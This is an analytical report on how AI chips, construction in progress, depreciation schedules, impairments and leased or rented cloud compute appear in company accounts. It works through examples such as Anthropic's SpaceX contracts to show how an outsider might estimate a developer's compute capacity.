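Government grants and taxes also affect the recorded cost. Under IFRS, a company may deduct a government grant from the recorded amount of the asset the grant helped to buy. Most US states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, so Epoch AI's cost model sets that tax at zero. A company that had to pay it would record a higher cost for the same machines.

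### Chips that are still under construction

A company may report its chips under construction in progress instead of servers. Chips often arrive while the data hall is still being built, and they stay in construction in progress at full cost, with the concrete and transformers, until the hall is ready.

Mark Maurer of the *Wall Street Journal* looked at the size of this line in a December 2025 article that Low (2025) reposted in *Investors Question AI Accounting Which Extends Useful Life, Buries Costs*. His figures are for the end of 2024:

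| Company | Construction in progress ($bn) | Rise over the year | Share of net fixed assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 50.6 | 44% | 30% |
| Amazon | 46.4 | 62% | 18% |
| Meta | 26.8 | 10% | 22% |
| Microsoft | No figure | | |

Maurer also cites Hudson Labs, which counted $214.5 billion of construction in progress at listed companies that were worth at least $2 billion and mentioned AI infrastructure in their filings. Construction in progress can make up nearly all of a small developer's reported property. Fermi America, which is developing a power and data centre campus in Texas, had $929 million of its $935 million of property in construction in progress at the end of 2025, according to edgar.tools.

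Gaurav Kumar, an accounting professor, told Maurer that the line was a "big hole" in which hyperscalers could bury costs. Jack Ciesielski, who runs an investment research firm, complained that it doesn't separate electronics from "hard physical stuff like buildings". He said investors want a split by project and component so they can see how much could become obsolete. Bobby Carnes, another accounting professor, thought matters improved only a little once a project was finished, because companies still don't say how long they expect the chips to be profitable.

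Owners have a strong reason not to leave chips idle. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to get new chips working in early 2025 but only about five weeks by the end of the year. On that basis, it estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 781,000 were in use and the other 8 per cent or so were waiting for power.

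The same lags give a rough figure for Alphabet. The recorded cost of its servers and network equipment rose by about $37 billion in 2025. If new equipment waited between five weeks and a quarter, about $4 billion to $9 billion of it would have been in construction in progress at any time, or 5 to 12 per cent of the $78.6 billion in that line at the year-end. The real amount is probably larger, because the $37 billion is net of the old machines Alphabet removed, and because construction in progress also includes servers that still need assembling. Even at twice those amounts, most of the line would not be servers. But this is an inference from another company's lags, and a single late building or power connection could leave several billion dollars' worth of chips uninstalled.

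The international standard IAS 16 requires companies to disclose how much they have spent on assets under construction. In 2009 the committee that interprets the standards added that it expected companies to provide more information when postponed projects become significant. American companies must include this spending in their property total but needn't show it separately, so Microsoft doesn't have to give a separate figure.

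In December 2025, FASB's chair, Rich Jones, told Maurer that it had no standard-setting project that would consider requiring a breakdown of construction in progress. He said readers of accounts were not telling FASB that they lacked the information they needed about property, though the board would do more outreach on better disclosures in general.

According to CFO Dive, the research project on data infrastructure that Jones added to the agenda four months later covers data centres, their financing, how companies use them and the contracts around them. The chair can open such a project without a board vote. In May the board voted to start a project on disclosure, but Bloomberg Law's *Private Credit Disclosure Is Focus of Accounting Board Project* (2026) reports that it covers private credit, meaning loans from non-bank lenders. FASB doesn't appear to have proposed any rule that would separate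 chips from buildings before they enter service.

### Training runs leave almost nothing in property

Property, plant and equipment doesn't include the models a developer trains, because they aren't physical assets. Models are usually not on the balance sheet at all, even though training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. US companies generally treat the cost of a training run as research and development and charge it to profit as they incur it. US software rules allow companies to capitalise some development costs, but a developer can seldom be sure in advance that a new model will work as hoped.

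Under US rules, a company capitalises research equipment that has an alternative future use, so a cluster it can use again stays on the balance sheet. The depreciation then counts as a research cost. The 1,000 chips that cost $40 million depreciate by $8 million a year, so a three-month run that occupies all of them adds $2 million of depreciation to research expense, plus electricity and salaries. The chips' book value would have fallen by the same $2 million if they had spent those months answering customers' questions.

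IFRS leaves more room to capitalise a model. A company must expense research, but it must capitalise development spending once the project passes several tests, including technical feasibility and probable future benefits. Depreciation on the chips can then become part of the model's cost. In the example, $2 million would move from property to intangible assets, which include software and patents. Adding property and intangible assets together to measure compute would count that $2 million of the chips' cost as capacity after it had been used up.

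A developer that rents its compute records neither the chips nor, usually, the model as an asset. OpenAI's 2025 accounts, made public by the journalist Ed Zitron, show costs of $34 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, close to half went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Customers mostly expense payments for cloud compute, so these payments add almost nothing to their reported property and equipment, however large the training run.

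## Correct for depreciation, write-downs and retired equipment

After subtracting buildings, software and ordinary servers from the property total, an estimator has a figure for AI chips alone. That figure depends on the chips' age as well as their number, because the owner deducts part of their cost every year whether or not the chips have slowed down.

### Old chips keep their speed

AI chips seldom wear out in the five or six years over which companies depreciate them. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the American supercomputing centre NCSA. Its operators ran 448 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days. They replaced four A100s and two H100s, which is 0.36 per cent of the A100s a year and 0.82 per cent of the H100s. With only two H100 replacements, the true H100 rate could easily be half or double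 that.

Some people also cite a much higher failure rate of 9 per cent a year. Zeoli traces it to Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model, which reported 220 interruptions from faulty GPUs and their memory in 54 days on 16,384 H100s. Most memory errors need only a restart, so the number of interruptions is a poor measure of how many chips Meta had to replace.

An owner who bought 100,000 H100s, lost 0.82 per cent of them a year and replaced none would still have about 97,000 after four years and 95,000 after six. If the owner had chosen a six-year life, straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, would have reduced their book value to zero by the end of the sixth year.

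The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statistical offices, distinguishes two measures of a country's capital. The net or "wealth" stock is what the surviving assets are worth to their owner on a given date. The productive stock is what those assets can still do, allowing for any efficiency lost through ageing. Anyone monitoring an AI developer's compute needs the productive stock, but a balance sheet is closer to the wealth stock.

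A machine's value and its output can fall at the same rate. The most important case, according to the OECD, is constant geometric depreciation. If a machine loses 20 per cent of its remaining output every year, its future output is always the same multiple of its present output, so its value also falls by 20 per cent a year. Chips behave more like light bulbs, which shine at full strength until they fail. A five-year-old chip computes as fast as it did when new, but it is worth less because it has fewer years of work left.

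Net book value also differs somewhat from the wealth stock. The OECD values every asset as if the owner had acquired it on the balance sheet date, whereas accountants start from the price the company paid. Rajgopal points out that when the price of computing falls fast, book values overstate what old capacity is worth.

### Two fleets with the same book value

Fleet X consists of 100,000 H100s, which its owner bought for $4.0 billion at the start of 2023 and depreciates over six years. By the end of 2026, the owner has depreciated four-sixths of the cost, leaving a net book value of $1.33 billion.

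The company that owns Fleet Y has just spent $1.33 billion on new chips at $50,000 each. Each chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so its 26,700 chips provide about 67,000 H100e.

| At the end of 2026 | Fleet X | Fleet Y | X to Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cost | $4.0bn | $1.33bn | 3 to 1 |
| Net book value | $1.33bn | $1.33bn | 1 to 1 |
| Value at today's prices | $0.66bn | $1.33bn | 0.5 to 1 |
| Capacity | 100,000 H100e | 67,000 H100e | 1.5 to 1 |

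The third row approximates the wealth stock. Fleet Y's owner paid about $19,800 per H100e, so 100,000 H100e would cost $1.98 billion new. Fleet X has a third of its six-year life left, so it is worth roughly a third of that, or $0.66 billion.

Using recorded cost instead of net book value overcorrects. Fleet X's recorded cost is three times Fleet Y's, but X has only about one and a half times the capacity, because its owner paid twice as much for each H100e. Dividing both recorded costs by one average price, say $30,000 per H100e, would give 133,000 H100e for X and 44,000 for Y. Dividing each purchase by the price in the year of purchase gives the right answer for both, but it requires recorded cost split by year of purchase, which none of the large developers publishes.

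Could an estimator work back from net book value instead? For chips of a single age the arithmetic is simple:

recorded cost = net book value × useful life ÷ (useful life − age)

For Fleet X this gives $1.33 billion × 6 ÷ 2 = $4.0 billion, or 100,000 chips. But when the chips are old, the result is very sensitive to the assumed useful life. Wrongly assuming five years instead of six gives $1.33 billion × 5 ÷ 1 = $6.7 billion, or 167,000 chips. Assuming 5.5 years gives 122,000.

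### When a year of useful life matters

When a company has built up its fleet over several years, the effect of the useful life depends on how fast its spending is growing. Suppose it buys chips in the middle of every year and adds up the cost still on the books at the end of the latest year. The share of each purchase's cost that remains is 1 − age ÷ useful life, until it reaches zero.

| Age of chips (years) | Left on a six-year life | Left on a five-year life | Spending if flat ($m) | Spending if it doubles yearly ($m) |
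|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.7% | 90% | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 75.0% | 70% | 100 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 58.3% | 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 41.7% | 30% | 100 | 12.5 |
| 4.5 | 25.0% | 10% | 100 | 6.3 |
| 5.5 | 8.3% | 0% | 100 | 3.1 |
| Net book value, six-year life | | | 300 | 150.8 |
| Net book value, five-year life | | | 250 | 141.9 |

If spending is flat, the chips still on the books are on average halfway through their lives, so net book value equals yearly spending × life ÷ 2. Cutting the life from six years to five therefore lowers net book value by about 17 per cent. If spending doubles every year, the same cut lowers it by about 6 per cent, because most of the money was spent on chips too new to have depreciated much under either schedule.

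The big buyers are closer to the second case. Zeoli puts the capital spending of the four largest at about $230 billion in 2024 and $380 billion in 2025, with guidance of about $670 billion for 2026. If spending grows 75 per cent a year, the one-year cut lowers net book value by 7 per cent. That error is smaller than the uncertainty about what a company paid for its racks, but it would grow if spending levelled off.

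When a company changes its estimate of equipment's useful life, it spreads the remaining book value over the new remaining life and leaves past depreciation unchanged (Sean, 2026, *GPU Depreciation Explained*). For example, equipment that cost $100 million and is three years into a six-year life has $50 million left on the books. If the company now shortens the life to five years, it charges $25 million a year for two years instead of $16.7 million a year for three. A year later the book value is $25 million. It would have been $33 million without the change, and $20 million if the company had used five years from the start. An outsider who knows only the current useful life will therefore miscalculate the age or cost of anything the company bought before the change.

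### The lives companies use

Sean's table, drawn from the latest annual reports, shows that most large owners depreciate their equipment over five to six years. The table below adds the earlier extensions of useful lives at Microsoft and Alphabet, with the dollar effects those companies reported at the time.

| Company | Life of servers now | Latest change to server lives | Effect the company gave |
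|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.5 years for most | Up to 5.5 years, January 2025 | 2025 depreciation $2.92bn lower, net income $2.59bn higher |
| Alphabet | Generally six | Four to six, January 2023 | 2023 depreciation $3.9bn lower |
| Microsoft | Two to six | Four to six, July 2022 | Operating income about $3.7bn higher in the following year (forecast) |
| Amazon | Six, or five for a subset | Subset cut from six to five, January 2025 | 2025 depreciation $1.4bn higher, net income $1.0bn lower |
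| CoreWeave | Six | Five to six, January 2023 | 2023 expenses $20m lower |

Amazon shortened server lives on the same day that Meta lengthened them. Amazon cited the pace of AI development, while Meta (2025) cited only a review of the lives of certain servers and network assets. Each change has a modest effect on book value in one year. Amazon's extra $1.4 billion of depreciation is 0.8 per cent of the $172.5 billion that edgar.tools (2026) gives as the recorded cost of its servers and networking equipment, and Meta's $2.92 billion reduction is 3 per cent of the equivalent figure. But the differences accumulate over time. At the end of 2026, $1 billion of servers from mid-2025 would have a book value of $700 million on Amazon's shorter life, $727 million on Meta's and $750 million on Alphabet's.

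Microsoft's range is too wide to be much use to an outsider. Under it, equipment bought for $1 billion two years ago could have a book value anywhere from zero to $667 million. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes the same wording from the annual report for the year to June 2026.

Smaller companies have mostly lengthened the useful lives they assign to their equipment too. Hudson Labs lists the IT services company Kyndryl and the cloud companies DigitalOcean and Fastly, which all went from five years to six.

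Changing the assumed life of a building can also change the reported total. On an earnings call in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that it would depreciate data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected hardly any benefit to profit in the coming year. The larger effect is on leases. A lease of the same length will cover less of a building's assumed life, so more of Microsoft's future data centre leases will count as operating leases. These are left out of property and equipment, even though the buildings will hold the same computing equipment.

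### Are the lives too long?

Michael Burry argues that hyperscalers understate depreciation by writing off their chips over too many years. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) quotes him calling this "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He wrote in November 2025 that companies buying more Nvidia chips should be shortening their depreciation schedules, because Nvidia releases a much better chip every two or three years. Instead, they lengthened them from three or four years to five or six. If his estimate of $176 billion in understated depreciation is right, the net book value of the companies' property will be too high by that amount at the end of 2028. This is equal to the price of 4.4 million chips at $40,000 each, although the companies would have no additional chips.

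Nvidia replied the same month in a memo to stock analysts. It argued that customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them, and that A100s, which first shipped in 2020, still run at high utilisation and have economic value. Zeoli adds that Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that the company was running seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation. Burry answered that a chip can be busy without being profitable. That is true, and Nvidia's evidence on utilisation doesn't show whether the older chips are profitable.

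Rental prices do address it. Zeoli collected these for one H100 for one hour:

| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | More than $8 | Rental |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Spot (no long contract) |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Spot |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Spot |

The one-year rental price of H100s hit its low almost exactly when Burry published his estimate. It then rose by 38 per cent in five months as demand exceeded supply, even though the chips were three years old. Shortages don't last for ever, so the rebound is weak evidence about what H100s will be worth in 2029, but it counts against the prediction that they would be nearly worthless by now.

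The A100, which has a longer record, rented for $4.10 an hour on Amazon's cloud in 2020 and now rents for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18 per cent a year. Running one costs about $0.40 an hour in electricity and data centre space. CoreWeave signed an A100 contract in August 2026 that lasts until 2029.

Resale prices are poor evidence of what a chip is worth at present, though they would be the most direct test. Rajgopal describes the market for used AI chips as thin, with prices that swing with shortages and gluts. He also notes that equipment can be worth much more to its owner than to any buyer, as Meta's ad-ranking machines probably are.

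Zeoli and Cooper both think the argument over how many years to depreciate chips misses a larger problem, but they disagree about what that problem is. Zeoli objects to charging the same amount every year. His example is an H100 that cost $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, and that customers are assumed to rent 70 per cent of the time. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third. At the March 2026 contract price, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years. The H100 earns half of its six-year total of $101,000 in the first two years, yet straight-line depreciation charges $6,667 every year.

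He prefers a textbook method called sum of the years' digits. For a six-year life, the digits 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 add up to 21, so the owner charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second and so on. That would be $11,400 in year one and $1,900 in year six. After four years, this method would leave 3/21 of Fleet X's cost, a book value of $0.57 billion instead of $1.33 billion on the same six-year life. Zeoli says nobody in the industry uses it. Car rental companies do revise their depreciation from used-car prices every quarter, and Hertz took a $245 million charge in late 2023 when electric cars lost resale value.

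Cooper isn't persuaded that the useful lives are unreasonable. He argues that different replacement plans can justify different lives for the same hardware. Residual value, the expected sale price, also narrows the gap in annual depreciation. A company that plans to sell a $40,000 chip for $16,000 after three years records $8,000 of depreciation a year, while one that keeps the chip for six years records $6,667. Managers also have reason to be realistic, since a life that proves too long leads to a visible loss later.

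His complaint is about components. IFRS requires a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, and US GAAP doesn't. Suppose a $10 million system contains $6 million of chips that will last four years and $4 million of racks, cabling and power equipment that will last nine. A company that depreciates the whole system over the average life of six years charges $1.67 million a year and has $3.33 million on the books after four years. A company that depreciates the parts separately charges $1.94 million a year for the first four years and then has $2.22 million on the books, all of it for the racks, cabling and power equipment. One company could therefore report a book value 50% higher than another's for an identical system after four years.

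None of this changes how much the chips can compute. Capacity depends on when owners switch them off, and the rental evidence favours the longer lives, since an A100 still earns about three times its running cost. But where power is scarce, an old chip occupies a connection that a newer one could use to do several times the work. Zeoli's $0.40 doesn't include the value of that lost opportunity, so an owner short of power might scrap chips that still cover their costs.

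### Write-downs under the two rulebooks

Falling rents can reduce a cluster's book value through impairment, but the US and international tests can give opposite answers for the same cluster. Suppose a cluster has a book value of $3.0 billion and its owner expects it to bring in $3.2 billion of cash over the next four years. Discounted at about 9 per cent a year, because later money is worth less, those receipts are worth $2.6 billion today, which accountants call the value in use. A buyer would pay $2.2 billion, the fair value.

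The undiscounted receipts cover the book value, so under US GAAP the owner records no loss. Under IFRS, the owner compares the book value with the recoverable amount, which the IFRS Foundation defines as the higher of value in use and fair value less the costs of disposal. The recoverable amount here is $2.6 billion, so the owner records a loss of $0.4 billion.

| $ billion | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
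| Book value | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Amount it must cover | 3.2 (undiscounted receipts) | 2.6 (value in use) |
| Loss | None | 0.4 |
| Book value afterwards | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Loss if expected receipts fall to 2.9 | 0.8 | About 0.6 |

In the last row, expected receipts fall by 9 per cent to $2.9 billion and no longer cover the book value. Under US GAAP, the owner must then write the cluster down to its fair value of $2.2 billion, a loss of $0.8 billion. Under IFRS, value in use falls in proportion to about $2.4 billion, and the loss grows from $0.4 billion to roughly $0.6 billion. A small change in a forecast that outsiders never see can therefore take a company reporting under US GAAP from no write-down to a larger one than its IFRS rival.

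IFRS and US GAAP also differ on reversing write-downs. IFRS requires a company to reverse a write-down if the asset's recoverable amount rises again, but only up to the book value the asset would have had without the write-down. US GAAP forbids such reversals for equipment a company continues to use. Suppose the cluster has four years of life left and the company has written it down to $2.6 billion. A year later, depreciation has reduced its book value to $1.95 billion, but without the write-down it would have been $2.25 billion. If rents have recovered and the cluster's recoverable amount is now $2.4 billion, a company under IFRS adds back $0.3 billion, so book value rises although the company has bought nothing. H100 rents rose by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026, so a company under IFRS could realistically have to make such a reversal.

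In practice, neither test affects the book value of most AI chips, because companies test them in groups and only when something suggests a loss. Under both rulebooks, a group is roughly the smallest set of assets whose cash flows are largely independent of the rest. Rajgopal observes that chips earn money jointly with software, data and engineers, which makes it hard to assign cash flows to any one of them. Suppose a cloud company's group has a book value of $60 billion and expected receipts of $90 billion. The group includes a cluster with a book value of $3.0 billion that will earn only $2.0 billion. The group passes by $30 billion, so the cluster stays on the books at $3.0 billion.

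The protection from write-downs is weaker for a company that rents whole clusters to single tenants, because each contract brings in its own cash. If a tenant leaves, the owner may have to test that cluster alone for impairment.

### What companies have actually written off

The impairments that the large American companies describe are mostly of assets other than training clusters. Amazon recorded about $1.3 billion of asset impairments in 2025, and its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* mention physical stores. Microsoft's impairment charges in the quarter to June 2026 were in its Xbox business.

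Early retirement is a more important route. A company that decides to scrap equipment early charges the remaining book value over the shorter period left, which is called accelerated depreciation. According to the filing that CapEdge reproduces, Amazon decided in late 2024 to retire some servers and networking equipment early and recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges in one quarter. Deep Quarry, an investment newsletter, reports that Amazon expected the decision to cost another $600 million in 2025.

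These sums are small compared with the whole fleet. If the equipment behind the $920 million was half depreciated, it originally cost about $1.8 billion, or less than 2 per cent of the $113.2 billion of servers and networking equipment that Amazon had on its books at the end of 2024. Amazon didn't say how much of it was AI hardware.

Ordinary retirements cause no charge if the equipment is fully depreciated, so outsiders have to infer them. Microsoft (2026) reported accumulated depreciation of $93.7 billion at the start of its year to June. Adding the year's depreciation charge of $34.3 billion gives $128.0 billion, but the closing figure was $118.7 billion. Microsoft therefore removed about $9 billion of depreciation from its books when it retired or sold assets, equal to about 3 per cent of the recorded cost of all its property at the start of the year. The same calculation gives $4.3 billion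 for Meta in 2025, also about 3 per cent.

Growth in recorded cost understates how much a company bought unless the estimator adds back the cost of retired equipment. Microsoft's line for servers, network equipment and software rose by $83 billion in the year. If all $9 billion of retirements were in that line, Microsoft brought about $92 billion into service, and ignoring retirements would miss a tenth of it. Most of the retired equipment probably predates the AI boom, so its share of capacity was much smaller than its share of cost.

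### Chips with a book value of zero

Cloud companies tend to keep chips for longer than their accounts assume. Google Cloud shut down its last Nvidia P100 instances in September 2026, which by Zeoli's count was nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud at eight years, and both companies retired the K80 at about seven. Zeoli says none of these chips were retired because they had stopped working.

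If a company depreciates chips over six years but runs them for eight, the chips in their last two years of use have no book value. They make up 25 per cent of the fleet at cost if spending is flat, 5 per cent if spending grows by 50 per cent a year, and about 1 per cent if it doubles each year. This omission from net book value is therefore minor today, but would grow if spending growth slowed. A100s bought in 2020 are reaching the end of a six-year schedule now, and H100s bought in 2023 will do so in 2029.

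Fully depreciated chips that are still in use add nothing to net book value, but recorded cost includes them if the company keeps them in its asset register. Amazon states that its recorded cost and accumulated depreciation both include fully depreciated assets. If a company removed such chips from its register while still using them, neither recorded cost nor net book value would include them, so an estimator should look for a statement like Amazon's.

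IAS 16 encourages but does not require companies to disclose the recorded cost of such equipment. The Australian version, issued by the AASB and based on the international text, also lists two voluntary disclosures that would help an estimator: the book value of equipment that a company has retired but isn't yet holding for sale, and fair value where it differs materially from book value.

For Fleet X in 2029, net book value would be zero and the recorded cost, if the owner disclosed it, would be $4.0 billion. An estimator could divide that cost by the 2023 price to get 100,000 chips, less the few thousand that had failed. The recorded cost would be less useful for a mixed fleet, because IAS 16 doesn't require owners to disclose the year of purchase, and $4.0 billion of A100s would have far less capacity than $4.0 billion of H100s. An A100's peak 8-bit speed is about a third of an H100's,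 although servers with either chip could cost similar amounts when new.

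## Add compute that is leased or bought as a cloud service

The corrections for price, software and age apply to chips on a company's own books. OpenAI and Anthropic have few such chips because they rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), which would buy about 12,000 chips at $40,000 each. Its compute and infrastructure expense over the same six months was $8.9 billion, and by June it had contracted with SpaceX alone for about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs.

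Anyone estimating a developer's capacity also has to look for rented compute, beyond the clusters the developer owns. Depending on the contract, the developer's accounts may show it as property, as a right-of-use asset (the balance-sheet value of the right to use a leased item), as an expense, or only as a commitment in the notes.

### The test for a lease

The American lease standard, ASC 842, and the international one, IFRS 16, use almost the same test. A contract contains a lease if it gives the customer control over the use of an identified asset for a period of time in exchange for payment, and otherwise it is a service.

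- *Identified asset.* The contract must concern particular machines, either because it names them or because the supplier has only one set that would do. Part of a larger asset qualifies if it is physically distinct, such as one hall of a data centre. A 30 per cent share of a pooled fleet doesn't.
- *Substitution.* The customer has no lease if the supplier can swap the machines for others throughout the contract and would gain from doing so. Replacing broken chips doesn't count as swapping. A customer that can't readily tell whether the supplier's right is real must assume that it isn't.
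- *Control of use.* The customer must receive substantially all the economic benefit from the machines and decide how and for what purpose to use them. It makes no difference who repairs them.

In one worked example in IFRS 16, a customer has an identified server for three years and decides what data to store on it, so the customer has a lease. In another, a telecoms company installs servers on the customer's premises but decides how to run them, so the customer has only bought a network service.

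| Contract | Particular machines? | Can the supplier swap them? | Who decides what they run? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster built for one developer | Yes | Only for repairs | Developer | Lease |
| 10,000 chips of a given type, reserved in a cloud region | Usually not | Usually | Developer | Service |
| Chips paid for by the hour, or a model paid for by the query | No | Yes | Developer for the chips, supplier for the model | Service |

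Accountants could disagree most about reserved chips. Cloud companies like to move customers between racks, and a right to do so normally makes the contract a service. But when nearly every chip is busy, the supplier may have no equivalent chips to swap in, so it can't use that right and the contract could count as a lease. Two developers with 10,000 reserved chips each could end up with different accounting because only one supplier had spare machines when they signed.

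### Where each contract appears

US GAAP divides leases into finance leases, which companies account for like purchases, and operating leases. A lease is typically a finance lease if it runs for most of the asset's remaining life, often taken as 75 per cent or more, or if the present value of the payments is at least about 90 per cent of the asset's price. IFRS does not make this distinction for lessees and treats nearly every lease like a finance lease.

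| Contract | US GAAP | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | Asset, often within property and equipment | Right-of-use asset, with its book value given for each class of asset |
| Operating lease | Right-of-use asset, outside property and equipment | As above |
| Lease of 12 months or less | Expense only, if the company chooses; yearly cost in a note | Same |
| Service | Expense; future minimum payments in a note | Same |

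A right-of-use asset is first recorded at roughly the present value of the fixed payments over the lease, excluding payments that depend on usage. Its value therefore depends on the length of the contract as well as the number of chips. Suppose a developer leases 10,000 chips at $2.50 an hour each, or $219 million a year, and discounts the payments at 6 per cent a year.

| Length of lease | Right-of-use asset on the first day ($m) | Chips |
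|---|---|---|
| 1 year, using the short-term exemption | 0 | 10,000 |
| 2 years | 412 | 10,000 |
| 3 years | 600 | 10,000 |
| 5 years | 944 | 10,000 |

The right-of-use asset then shrinks as the contract runs down, much like the book value of an owned chip, and jumps back up if the developer renews. Adding right-of-use assets to property and dividing by a chip price would make it look as if the developer on a five-year lease had more than twice as many chips as the one on a two-year lease.

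### SpaceX and Anthropic

A contract worth tens of billions of dollars can leave almost nothing on the customer's balance sheet. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use part of SpaceX's two computing clusters, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026), described the contracts as "Cloud Services Agreements". Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the final prospectus in June added that notice could begin only after an initial three months. At the full rate, 35 to 37 months of payments total $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion.

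The accounting for SpaceX's deal with Anthropic doesn't depend on what the deal is called, though Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, described it as a 180-day lease. Anthropic announced that it would have all the capacity of Colossus 1, so the machines are easy to identify and SpaceX has few others to swap in. Colossus II is less clear, because SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model there and might be free to move Anthropic from one group of racks to another. The Colossus 1 part of the deal could therefore be a lease and the Colossus II part a service.

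If the contract is a lease, the next step is to decide its length. Under both rulebooks, a lease stops being enforceable once each side can leave without the other's permission and with no more than an insignificant penalty. On the June terms, the enforceable period is three months plus 90 days, or about six months. The table uses a 6 per cent discount rate and excludes the reduced early fee and any separate charge for power and staff.

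| Treatment of the June contract | Months of payments counted | Right-of-use asset ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Service | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month lease, with the short-term exemption | 0 | 0 |
| Six-month lease, without the exemption | 6 | 7.4 |
| Lease to May 2029 | 36 | 41 |

The three-year reading in the last row has some support. In 2019 the committee that interprets the international standards decided that "penalty" covers the wider economic consequences of leaving as well as any fee in the contract, and the American definition is broad too. A developer that couldn't serve its customers without Colossus would lose a lot by leaving. But a lessee counts the later months only if it is reasonably certain to stay, and Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, which makes a three-year reading hard to defend.

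Anthropic then agreed to pay much more. Its October prospectus put the SpaceX agreements at up to $120.5 billion, running into 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which was expected in December. The initial periods now end in January and March 2027, and the 90 days follow, so either side could leave one agreement by early April and the other by the end of May. Even at the full rate, Anthropic's firm payments from December to the end of May would be at most $18.6 billion, or 15 per cent of the $120.5 billion.

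The new dates bring the later agreement close to the 12-month limit for a short-term lease. If its term began in early May 2026, the minimum would be almost 13 months and a lessee would have to record an asset, but a start in June or later would qualify it for the exemption. The prospectus doesn't give start dates for the agreements.

The exit clause also affected what SpaceX published. When SEC staff asked in May whether it had considered filing the agreements as exhibits, SpaceX answered that its business didn't substantially depend on them. It cited the 90-day notice and said it could easily redeploy the chips to other customers or use them for its own models.

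### How the cost reaches Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 suggest that some of its compute is recorded as an expense with no matching asset. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute "under short-term commitments" and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The short-term commitments made up about half of its $9.86 billion compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter.

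Anthropic doesn't name the supplier of that compute. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) presents the two figures together but does not treat them as the same payments. They probably are the same payments, since no other Anthropic supplier is known to sell on such short terms at a similar scale.

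The expense alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic also recorded a right-of-use asset, because a service, a short-term lease and an operating lease all appear as a steady cost on the income statement. "Short-term commitments" is a commercial description and may not match the accounting category. US companies must report the cost of material short-term leases separately in the lease note, so a figure of around $5 billion there would mean that Anthropic treats the deal as a short-term lease. A much smaller figure would suggest a service or a longer lease, and the right-of-use balance would help to distinguish between them.

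For capacity the expense is more useful than the asset, because it covers all four treatments. Epoch AI has a simple method for converting it:

H100e rented = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price of one H100e for one hour × 8,760 hours)

The June contract allows a rough check. At $2.75 an hour, the September spot price of an H100, $1.25 billion a month would rent about 620,000 H100e. The contract covered about 325,000 GPUs, equivalent to 325,000 H100e if all were H100s and about 820,000 if all were Nvidia's newer GB200s. The estimate falls within that range, but the range is wide.

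Mixed prices also distort the capacity estimate. Anthropic states that its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute on multi-year contracts. If the premium were 50 per cent, dividing the whole $9.86 billion by the long-term price would overstate Anthropic's capacity by about 20 per cent. Because Anthropic disclosed the $5.0 billion separately, an estimator can divide each part by its own price.

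The same method needs an adjustment before it can be used to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, because two developers with equal fleets could report different compute expenses. Anthropic pays for the compute that its cloud partners use to sell Claude models to their own customers, and books all the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI didn't pay for the compute behind Microsoft's equivalent sales, and booked only its 20 per cent share of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that cloud partners' sales of Claude used roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

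### From cloud contracts to leased chips

Anthropic has begun to lease chips directly and put them in data centres that partners run for it, which it calls Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the payments under its five-year leases at $125.2 billion, excluding interest. Global Data Center Hub identifies Broadcom as the lessor in the five-year equipment leases. In some of these deals, a separate vehicle legally owns the chips and uses the lease payments to repay its lenders, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute*.

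These chips should appear on Anthropic's balance sheet. If they last the six years that most large owners assume, a five-year lease covers 83 per cent of their life and would normally count as a finance lease. If Anthropic assumed eight years, the lease would cover 63 per cent, and the classification would depend on the value of the payments. The leases, at $125.2 billion, are larger than the $98.0 billion at which Meta recorded all its servers and network assets at the end of 2025.

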